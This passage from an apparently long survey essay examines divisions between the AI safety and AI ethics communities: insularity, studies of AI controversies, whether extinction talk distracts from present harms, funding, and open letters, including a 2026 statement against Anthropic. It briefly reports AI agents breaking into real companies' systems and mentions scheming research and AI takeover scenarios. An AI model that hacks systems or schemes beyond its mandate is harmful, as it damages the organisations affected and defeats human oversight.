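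An account of how people came to fear AI can't show whether the fear is justified. Cancer researchers also have their own funders, mentors and prizes, and that doesn't make their conclusions wrong. Ahmed's findings would count against the safety community's beliefs if the community's habits let errors go uncorrected, for instance if praise on a forum depended on the author's status and not on whether the result later held up.

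### Safety researchers on their own insularity

Many people in AI safety accept that the field is too closed. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, who were asked between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes their movement had made. They didn't agree on any one mistake, but common answers included being too insular, thinking too little for themselves and relying too much on theory. Some also regretted supporting the leading AI companies because they thought this support had encouraged a race.

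The same interviews are evidence that people in the field don't all think alike. Seven interviewees broadly accepted the standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and couldn't get anyone from Yudkowsky's institute, so the numbers don't measure how common each view is. But a newcomer could clearly find senior people who disagreed about the field's basic assumptions.

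People who work outside academic channels usually defend the practice on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, and overworked reviewers are handing papers to ChatGPT. Someone who expects AGI within two years may see little point in waiting for peer review.

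Speed is a good reason to post results early, and researchers can still submit the same paper to a conference, as many in machine learning do. In 2023, David Krueger listed three typical answers he got when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only the third answer concerns time, and the first comes close to describing insularity.

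Trust saves time in hiring as well. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, said it was much easier to take people he already knew than to vet strangers. The Alignment Forum similarly requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment isn't enough. These rules keep out a lot of poor material, but they also make it harder for a capable outsider to tell the forum's members that they are wrong.

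Funding and personal relationships connect people in the field. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, and that a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism funds much of the field's training. Researchers at companies, nonprofits and funders often live near one another in San Francisco, Berkeley or London, and some are couples. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from inside the network it describes.

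Closed circles harm research if they lead people to miss mistakes or repeat old work. Transformer gives two possible examples. Researchers in language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the existing literature and rediscover known methods. Other scientists have compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. Researchers who wanted apes to talk saw language in ambiguous gestures, and people who already fear rogue AI may likewise read too much into a model's odd behaviour. The scientists who made this comparison take the risk seriously and want better experiments.

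Insularity also has political disadvantages. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. A reader of the article on insularity added in a comment to Transformer that safety researchers mostly talk to one another and so have never developed language that works for anyone else.

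### A code for safety research

Navaie proposes eight formal principles as a remedy. Alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Navaie thinks this calls for stricter standards of evidence than showing that a system can do something, such as translate better. For example, at least one independent team should try to disprove a major safety claim before anyone relies on it, and researchers who withhold material because it is dangerous or commercially sensitive should list what they left out, explain why, and say how others could get access.

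Such rules would make trust less important, because an outsider could check a claim without knowing the person who made it. Following them would also take time, which many safety researchers think they lack. Navaie accepts that the code has drawbacks and that a laboratory that adopted it alone could fall behind its competitors.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met the standard for openness. None cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie regards this last finding as the strongest, but authors can hardly cite a replication of a paper they haven't published yet. Finding independent checks would require searching later papers that cite each of the ten.

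Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code, from 0 (absent) through 1 (partial) to 2 (met), and writes that independent verification was near zero in every group. The published averages don't support this:

| Type of paper | Number | Independent verification | Accounting for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red-teaming and safety evaluation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
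| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the red-teaming group averaged zero for verification. The other six papers were in groups that averaged 0.75 or 1, roughly partial credit. The result for uncertainty is clearer, since no paper kept the kind of structured record of unknowns that Navaie recommends. Neither exercise compares alignment with another field. Navaie says that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI too, so the missing checks may reflect a habit common across machine learning rather than safety researchers' insularity.

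### Which disputes experts name

The Shaping AI project studied disputes about AI rather than a single community. It covered disputes between 2012 and 2022 in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada. Its *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) describes the three stages of the British part.

In autumn 2021 the team asked British experts on AI and society to name the most important controversies of the previous ten years, including any that others had overlooked. Facial recognition in schools, streets and transport came up most often. Corporate research culture, data and biased systems were also prominent, and one answer was a person, Timnit Gebru. Many answers were about how the industry builds AI rather than a particular use of it, including secrecy, the taking of data without consent, exploited workers and companies' control over infrastructure.

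The team then chose five disputes for which the experts had suggested many publications, and collected English-language tweets about each. They recorded what people disagreed about, who took part, how many replies a tweet drew and how long the reply chains grew. In March 2023, about 35 experts met in London to judge whether each dispute was in good or bad shape, for instance whether the right people had taken part and whether anyone could solve the problem.

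| Dispute | What it was about | What the workshop concluded |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | The reoffending score that ProPublica investigated | A narrow American case that exposed a much larger social problem |
| NHS and DeepMind | Sharing patients' data with a Google company | Rules existed and nobody followed them, which is fairly easy to fix; corporate control of public data is not |
| "Gaydar" | A 2017 study that predicted sexual orientation from photographs | Serious harm is likely, though the public may overestimate the technology |
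| "Stochastic parrots" | The costs and risks of large language models | Hard to solve, because a few companies control both the research and its use |
| Machine learning | Whether this method can lead to AGI | Affects nearly everyone, while regulators stay a step behind |

Activists and people from the technology industry were especially prominent on Twitter, and academics were also visible. Policymakers, doctors and lawyers played a large part only in the dispute over patients' data. That dispute also had the clearest rules, and it later helped patients get involved in the health service's contracts with technology companies. In all five disputes, people worried about the concentration of power in the technology industry.

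Corporate power and lack of transparency are prominent among the problems that Shaping AI singles out from the experts' answers, but existential risk is absent. The closest topic is a dispute over whether machine learning could produce AGI, not over what AGI might do to people. The answers are useful evidence of what one group of experts cared about before ChatGPT, but weak evidence that existential risk matters less, because the team consulted specialists in AI and society, a field close to AI ethics and critical AI. Alignment researchers would have given different answers. The team also asked about controversies, and disputes over things that have happened are easier to remember than disputes over things that might happen. O'Donovan and colleagues questioned a far broader group of researchers in 2024 and also found that few named existential risk as their main worry, so the choice of experts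 probably doesn't explain the whole result.

### From deep disputes to wide ones

The consultation ran in all four countries from 2021 to 2023, which included the months when generative AI became famous. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of dispute in the answers. They call one kind "frictions", which arise when people use a particular system in a particular place. The other kind concerns generative AI such as ChatGPT and touches lightly on many subjects. Over the period, the second kind displaced the first. Poletti and colleagues describe this as a shift from deep to wide controversies.

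The difference affects who can do something about a problem. If a court uses a faulty score, the defendants have a grievance, lawyers can represent them and an official can stop using the score. If millions of people feel vaguely uneasy about chatbots, nobody in particular represents them and it's unclear who they should complain to. Poletti and colleagues therefore think deep disputes are especially valuable for democratic control of AI. Because the British answers date from 2021 and the whole consultation lasted until 2023, some of the apparent change over time might be a difference between countries. But the change matches the course of public debate since then.

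A safety researcher could object that this way of judging disputes favours harm with identifiable victims. Extinction would affect everyone but has no victims yet, so it can only ever be a wide controversy. That doesn't make it less important, but it helps explain why campaigners against it have struggled to find a constituency. Unlike people who lost a job or a benefit because of an algorithm, they have no specific complaint and have to persuade everybody else to share their fear.

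Researchers also disagree about what such disputes are. The British team calls AI a "super-controversy" in an article listed in Human-IST's *Big Data & Society* (2025), a Swiss institute's announcement of a special issue on AI controversies. The team may have wanted a new word because the experts in its consultation named very different systems, from a court's risk score to a hospital's kidney app or a chatbot, but kept returning to the same few companies and the same complaints about data and secrecy. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism*, a preprint, argues that this approach still treats public anger too much like an expert debate. In its view, people who attack AI are often continuing an existing political conflict on a new subject, and researchers who look for well-argued criticism will miss them.

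Shaping AI's findings on the news media are less detailed. In all four countries, the industry's promotional claims strongly influenced discussion in the press, research and public policy. In April 2023 the project complained that a narrow range of industry voices dominated the debate, citing Elon Musk and the open letter calling for a pause as its example. A safety organisation had published that letter, so the project was treating a safety campaign as part of the industry the campaign wanted to slow down. Many ethics researchers and critical scholars also see the safety movement as part of the industry, a view that would astonish many people in the movement.

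### Who studies whom

Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety from a position close to its critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that equivalent work on AI ethics is largely lacking. Researchers have studied the ethics and critical communities in other ways, but mostly as members of those communities.

Laufer and colleagues combined their map of FAccT's citations with a survey of people who had written, reviewed or organised for the conference. They emailed 918 people, and 60 replied. Respondents complained about peer review, a lack of inclusivity and the conference's close ties to industry, and asked its organisers to be more open about those ties. Outsiders make similar complaints about AI safety. Of the 54 people who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". If those 54 were a random sample, conservatives and libertarians would very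 probably make up less than 6% of the community. The respondents were volunteers, so the true share may be higher, but the result gives some support to the claim that the field is politically one-sided. Laufer and colleagues all place themselves on the left and say they began the study partly because they thought FAccT lacked political variety.

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) examines papers published at FAccT and AIES to find out what the field's members treat as an ethical question and what they leave out. Papers can show which subjects a community prefers, but not who recommended whom for a job or which ideas people drop because a colleague would disapprove.

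The closest thing to fieldwork on critical AI is a study three early-career researchers made of themselves. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) recorded 16 hours of discussion over six months about their experience of computer science, analysed their notes separately and then agreed on common themes. One data science course had them predict insurance risk from medical records. The assignment required them to delete patients whose data were unusual, and they realised they were deleting people like themselves. A discussion question was about the effect on such patients, but an automatic grader accepted only the "cleaned" data.

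Their account shows, better than any survey in this field, how a technical convention can feel to someone it works against. It also has obvious limits. All three study at private American universities, and they write in a single collective voice, so readers can't tell which events happened to whom. They describe how critical scholars experience mainstream AI research, but say less about how critical scholars treat people who disagree with them. Still, they describe feeling like outsiders in computer science and finding relief in a community that took their ideas seriously, and Ahmed heard something very similar from people in AI safety.

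The idea of an epistemic community can be applied beyond AI safety. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied it to AI researchers generally, as a network of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them a voice in policy. It counted campaigns for ethics and safety and protests against company decisions among the network's activities. AI ethics also has its own conferences, foundations, respected books and policy institutes. An ethnographer could ask how its members build careers, which claims they accept without checking, and what happens to a doctoral student at FAccT who says that extinction is a serious possibility.

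Until someone studies both communities in the same way, nobody can say whether AI safety is unusually insular or has just been described in more detail. Part of the contrast between the two fields may come from the observers, because critics have written about safety with some hostility, while ethics researchers have written about themselves with some sympathy. A mixed team could reduce this problem by spending equal time in both communities and asking the same questions in each. Bo and colleagues, who interviewed researchers from both sides, are one such mixed team. They come from fields such as responsible AI and human–computer interaction, and three of them also work on technical AI safety.

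## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many ethics researchers and critical scholars think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The best experiment on this found that warnings about extinction did not make ordinary readers less worried about present harms. Nobody has properly tested whether such warnings lead legislators to devote less time, funders less money, or researchers less of their careers to those harms.

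### The argument written out

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the distraction argument in roughly this form:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
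   - Political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that may exist one day.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. They find the argument largely unsupported but accept that some distraction is possible. Uuk, a coauthor, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and so has an interest in this conclusion.

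The hardest question to answer is how much attention talk of extinction takes from present harms, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. When a minister spends an hour on extinction, victims of biased software lose out only if the minister would otherwise have spent that hour on their problems rather than on an unrelated issue such as fisheries.

Some people who argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, worry about the public's attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explains that the public might lose sight of other dangers because attention is finite and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Others worry about policymakers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned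 that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in 2023 that putting hypothetical harm first also diverts resources. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a Washington Post article from that year that described students at elite universities as fixated on an AI apocalypse, so talk of extinction may divert talent too. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific American, accused AI laboratories of producing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

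### Headlines and public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws the public's attention away from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about its immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

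Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

| Rating | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
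| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The existential headlines therefore made people more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could do immediate harm. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

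Only the −0.42 estimate supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Judging by the June experiment's P value, concern probably did not fall by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, though a smaller fall remains possible.

Participants saw the headlines once, and they could rate every risk as high, which someone dividing a budget can't do. The control group read nothing, so the experiment shows the effect of adding extinction stories to people's reading. But an editor who runs an extinction story may have to drop one about a wrongful arrest. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate dangers would be closer to that choice.

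When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the finding for individuals but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators an open question.

### What the news covers

The effect on the public also depends on how many extinction stories people see. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9%.

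Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen. But that is an average over almost three years, and the share may have been much higher in the spring of 2023. The count also weights a front-page story the same as a short item, and it relies on a language model that classified some kinds of risk poorly.

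If the supply of attention were fixed, outlets that write more about extinction would write less about everything else. The evidence is mixed. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related analysis of American news, found that right-leaning outlets also wrote more about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%), often meaning bias against conservatives. But they wrote less about economic and environmental harm (25.7% against 36.7%). Their politics probably explain this better than their interest in extinction.

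Overall attention to AI's dangers has also grown. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release, which left room for more coverage of both kinds of risk. Such growth can be missed in studies that measure only shares. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds that some themes receive proportionally less coverage than before, but the number of stories about them may still have risen. If privacy stories went from 20 in 100 to 30 in 300, for example, their share would halve even though there were more of them.

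Swoboda and colleagues also rely on 2023 counts by an AI governance writer closer to the safety camp. Google searches for most of the ethics researchers and organisations on the writer's list held steady or rose after that spring's extinction warnings. A statistical model linked interest in existential risk to more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, but found no clear effect for most topics. The writer called this weak evidence because the model probably left out other influences on what people search for.

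Some people who want the public to take AI risk seriously doubt that talk of extinction holds people's attention at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They wrote before the prominent warnings of September 2026, so the claim may need updating.

### Legislators and companies

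Swoboda and colleagues think the weak premise in the argument that extinction talk distracts legislators is that legislators turned to future AI at all. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

These examples show that legislators did not abandon present harms, but present harms may still have lost some attention. California's legislature spent time on SB 1047, which never became law. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, which they consider natural for an international meeting. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. A critic could reasonably say that this drew official attention away from present harms, at least during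 the two-day summit.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks and 11 as mainly about long-term ones, and articles on short-term risks increased more after ChatGPT's release. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74, none of them about long-term risk. But nine of those 14 did not focus on risk at all, so the politicians were not mainly writing about present harms either.

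Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies' talk of future catastrophe makes present harm look small and their own expertise indispensable. The article, written for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on present harms, contrasts this with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Its main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the wording of the May 2023 statement on extinction and praised American companies' voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

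Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the tobacco industry. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, and one that advertised them would risk stricter regulation. They think the causal premise is the weak one, since technology executives had money and access long before anyone in government discussed extinction. The same objection applies to von der Leyen's case, because ordinary lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States could also explain her change of course.

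Companies can also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that present problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about AI were speculative. So a company can resist safety rules by pointing to present harms, or ethics rules by pointing to future ones. Internal documents would be the best evidence of a company's intent, as they were for tobacco companies. Lobbying records could show whether the companies that warn most about extinction lobby hardest against rules on discrimination or privacy.

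### Money and careers

Swoboda and colleagues examine four effects, none of which concerns grants or careers. The investment they discuss is commercial, and they attribute its growth to ChatGPT. The claim that talk of extinction draws funding away from present harms therefore needs separate evidence, and the funding gap between the fields is large.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists donations that add up to about $566 million for 2025, $409 million of it from Coefficient Giving. The amounts it expects for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Manifund, which funds AI safety, warns that many of the figures are guesses and that some money appears twice.

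The largest recent pledge on the other side is much smaller. Ten foundations have promised an average of $100 million a year for five years, for work on the arts and education as well as on labour and democracy (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). In May, Almeida (2026) reported in *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* that the first awards totalled $8 million for twelve organisations.

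AI safety and AI ethics mostly have different donors, so this gap doesn't show that safety took money from ethics. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) suggests that within effective altruism, spending on AI and other longtermist causes has left less money for global health. If so, this spending hurt people who needed malaria nets and may not have reduced funding for AI ethics at all.

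Some ethics organisations raised more money after the warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The safety-leaning writer who collected these figures acknowledged that foundations may take many months to change their priorities. Competition is more plausible where one budget could pay for both kinds of work, as with the £100 million that Britain gave its taskforce on AI models.

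There is less evidence on talent. Ahmed's fieldwork found that a prominent careers site had steered newcomers towards safety on the grounds that AI ethics already had plenty of people. Yet Silva and Oduro counted almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers at leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Ethics might have grown even faster without competition from safety, but nobody has followed individual students to find out.

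Whether safety funding is well spent is a separate question from whether it takes money from ethics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk should be as strong as the policy interest in it, and disputes one of the main arguments, that AI systems will tend to seek power. If that criticism is right, some safety funding is wasted even if ethics would never have received it. But moving money from ethics to safety could be the right decision if the danger is real and large.

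### The reverse charge

Concern about present harms could also draw attention away from catastrophic risk. One of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 was that a law about the largest models overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised ones. He also feared that the bill would burden California's companies, so it is hard to say how much the first reason mattered.

Hoes and Gilardi could test whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, because one of their groups read only about immediate dangers. Their article gives regression results only for the existential headlines, but they have published the data, so anyone can compare the groups.

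In a survey of 82 people by a student on an AI safety course, answering questions about AI safety first did not make people less concerned about biased AI, nor did the reverse order make them less concerned about safety. People who thought about safety first were more supportive of policies against bias. But with about 40 people in each group, the survey could have detected only a large effect, and the student hoped to show that the two causes help each other.

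### How to test the funding version

A good test would compare foundations that can fund any work on AI with those that have a fixed mission, such as civil rights. ChatGPT affected both groups, but only the first could respond to the extinction warnings of spring 2023 by moving money into safety.

Researchers would collect both groups' grants from 2018 to 2026 and sort them into safety, present harms and everything else. Suppose that after the warnings, the fixed-mission foundations raised their annual spending on present harms from $10 million to $16 million, while the flexible ones raised theirs from $10 million to $13 million. If both groups' spending had grown at the same rate before 2023, the $3 million gap would be an estimate of how much was diverted from present harms. If the flexible foundations also reached $16 million while funding safety, the safety money would have come from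 somewhere other than the present-harms budget.

The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX in November 2022 provides a second test, because it suddenly removed a major safety funder for reasons unrelated to AI ethics. If the fields compete for the same money, foundations that supported both should have cut their ethics grants to rescue safety projects. ChatGPT was released the same month and could also have changed what foundations funded, so this test, too, needs a comparison with the foundations whose missions were fixed.

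To study career choices, researchers could follow people who narrowly missed a place on a safety fellowship. If many went into AI ethics, the fellowships are probably taking people from that field, but not if nearly all became software engineers. People from both camps should agree in advance how to classify the grants and jobs and how large a diversion would count as a distraction.

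## Who signs whose open letters, and who sits in joint bodies

Open letters come with lists of names, so they are the easiest place to look for alliances between the communities. But people can sign the same text for different reasons, even while hoping for opposite results. A missing name is even weaker evidence, because the person may have refused to sign or may never have been asked.

The closest thing to a study of signatories' reasons supports this caution. In 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred signatories of that spring's letter calling for a pause in AI development. Relatively few of those who answered saw AI as a looming threat to humanity, so among them a signature did not reliably indicate a fear of extinction. Many did not expect a pause to happen. The students heard from only some of the hundred, and their findings may not hold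 for the many thousands who signed later.

### From a pause to a prohibition

| Text | Organiser | What it asks for | Some signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak |
| Reply to the pause letter, March 2023 | "Stochastic parrots" authors | Transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell |
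| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Global priority for the risk of extinction | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A conditional ban on superintelligence | Hinton, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | Public rejection of Anthropic's "attempt to amass power" | Émile Torres, Nate Soares, Guillaume Verdon |

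AI ethics researchers could have written much of the pause letter. It cited the "stochastic parrots" paper, warned about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for audits, watermarks and liability for harm. But it also asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might one day replace them.

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, including watermarks, but thought hype and fearmongering overshadowed them. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for the harm their products do, and they objected to any framing that blamed imaginary digital minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

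Roytburg and Miller cite "broad support" for the moratorium as evidence that the ethics and safety communities share a critique of unrestrained AI. Support was broad, but some of the best-known ethics researchers publicly rejected the letter. They also cite the founding of laboratories such as Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and Safe Superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence is trying to build superintelligence, which Gebru thinks nobody should do, so the two laboratories have little in common beyond dissatisfaction with the large companies.

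Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It makes no proposals, which avoided arguments over them. The organisers thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and hoped a short text would help.

It also made signing easy for companies. CIO Dive reported more than 300 signatories, including Microsoft's chief technology officer and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The three chief executives had not signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop training their next models. Ethics researchers who already saw talk of extinction as a company strategy took the list as further evidence. A company head could also have signed out of real fear, and readers can't tell the motive from the sentence alone.

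Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in a published reply that more urgent risks deserved greater weight, and that measures against extinction could concentrate power in the companies building AI. They also doubted that runaway AI was close.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 again included a demand. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that the signatories called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition, unusual for a safety text, means that even a perfectly safe superintelligence would need public consent, which is close to what critical scholars ask of any powerful technology.

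A critical scholar who considers superintelligence a marketing story has little reason to ban it, and might worry that a ban would lend the story credibility. Accelerationists oppose a ban because they want superintelligence built. The signatories were varied mostly because they included people from outside the AI debate, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served in Democratic administrations. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this time.

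An open letter of October 2026, written after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, made demands closer to ordinary regulation. Bengio, Hinton and some 400 other scientists asked for an international regulator and public disclosure of breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). They also wanted developers to deny internet access by default to models capable of hacking (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). People can want companies to disclose breaches whatever they think about extinction, so a letter like this could attract ethics researchers who would never sign one about superintelligence.

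### The statement against Anthropic

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in 2023. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the sale at more than $81 billion, the largest ever.

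The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the Center as joining a "rare coalition", but Hiscott and Hendrycks report in its own newsletter that the Center led the effort. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026), and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

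The list includes people from every camp. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, comes from AI ethics. Torres and Simone Browne, a scholar of surveillance and race, come from critical AI. Verdon founded effective accelerationism under the name "Beff Jezos". Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, thinks superintelligence would kill everyone.

The wording helps explain how these people could sign the same text. The claim that AI could escape human control appears only as Anthropic's warning, so signatories don't have to believe it. They can accuse Anthropic of recklessness if they do, or of hypocrisy if they don't. One signatory, Thomas Dietterich, turned down AI Impacts' survey because of what he saw as its "AI-doomer" perspective.

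People with opposing views can accept the phrase "self-serving regulation" even more easily. Accelerationists have long complained that safety rules protect large companies from small ones. The Center has nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people support the same measure for different reasons. These signatories agree on less than that, because some want stricter laws for Anthropic and others want fewer laws for everyone.

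AI safety is also much better represented than AI ethics or critical AI. Of the 92 people named on the statement's website, about 20 work or campaign on AI safety, about a dozen are mathematicians, and only a handful come from AI ethics or critical AI. Gebru, Bender, Hinton and Bengio are not named, but this doesn't prove that any of them refused. The organisers presumably chose which of more than 1,000 names to display, so the proportions may differ in the full list.

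Several signatories promote open-source AI and may have had their own grievance against Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, against restrictions on open-weight models, which users can download and modify. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban and described less capable open models as "a public good". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts such models, signed the statement against Anthropic. When CIO Dive reported on the extinction statement, nobody from his company had signed it.

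The organisers single out Anthropic because, in their view, it is the only one of the competitors that presents itself as a safety company. Wolf's signature shows that the statement does not rank companies by the harm they have done, since OpenAI's agents, not Anthropic's, had hacked Hugging Face that year.

Some critics of that image have never cared much about self-improving AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic's policies have always focused on future catastrophe and neglected harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". Her conclusion resembles the Center's, but a firm commitment to pause before building self-improving AI, which would answer the Center's main charge, would do little to address hers.

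Torres also remains critical of the safety movement's philosophy. Two weeks after the statement appeared, Torres warned in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, giving them an excuse to put human needs second. Torres's fellow signatories include leaders of the movements that Torres and Gebru group under the acronym TESCREAL.

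Other critics of the industry are willing to benefit from fears they don't share. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, flatly rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks that belief in it may strengthen the movement against large technology companies. An alliance formed for this practical reason could last as long as both sides oppose the same firms, but would come under strain once the two sides had to decide what should replace them.

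### Whether to work at AI companies

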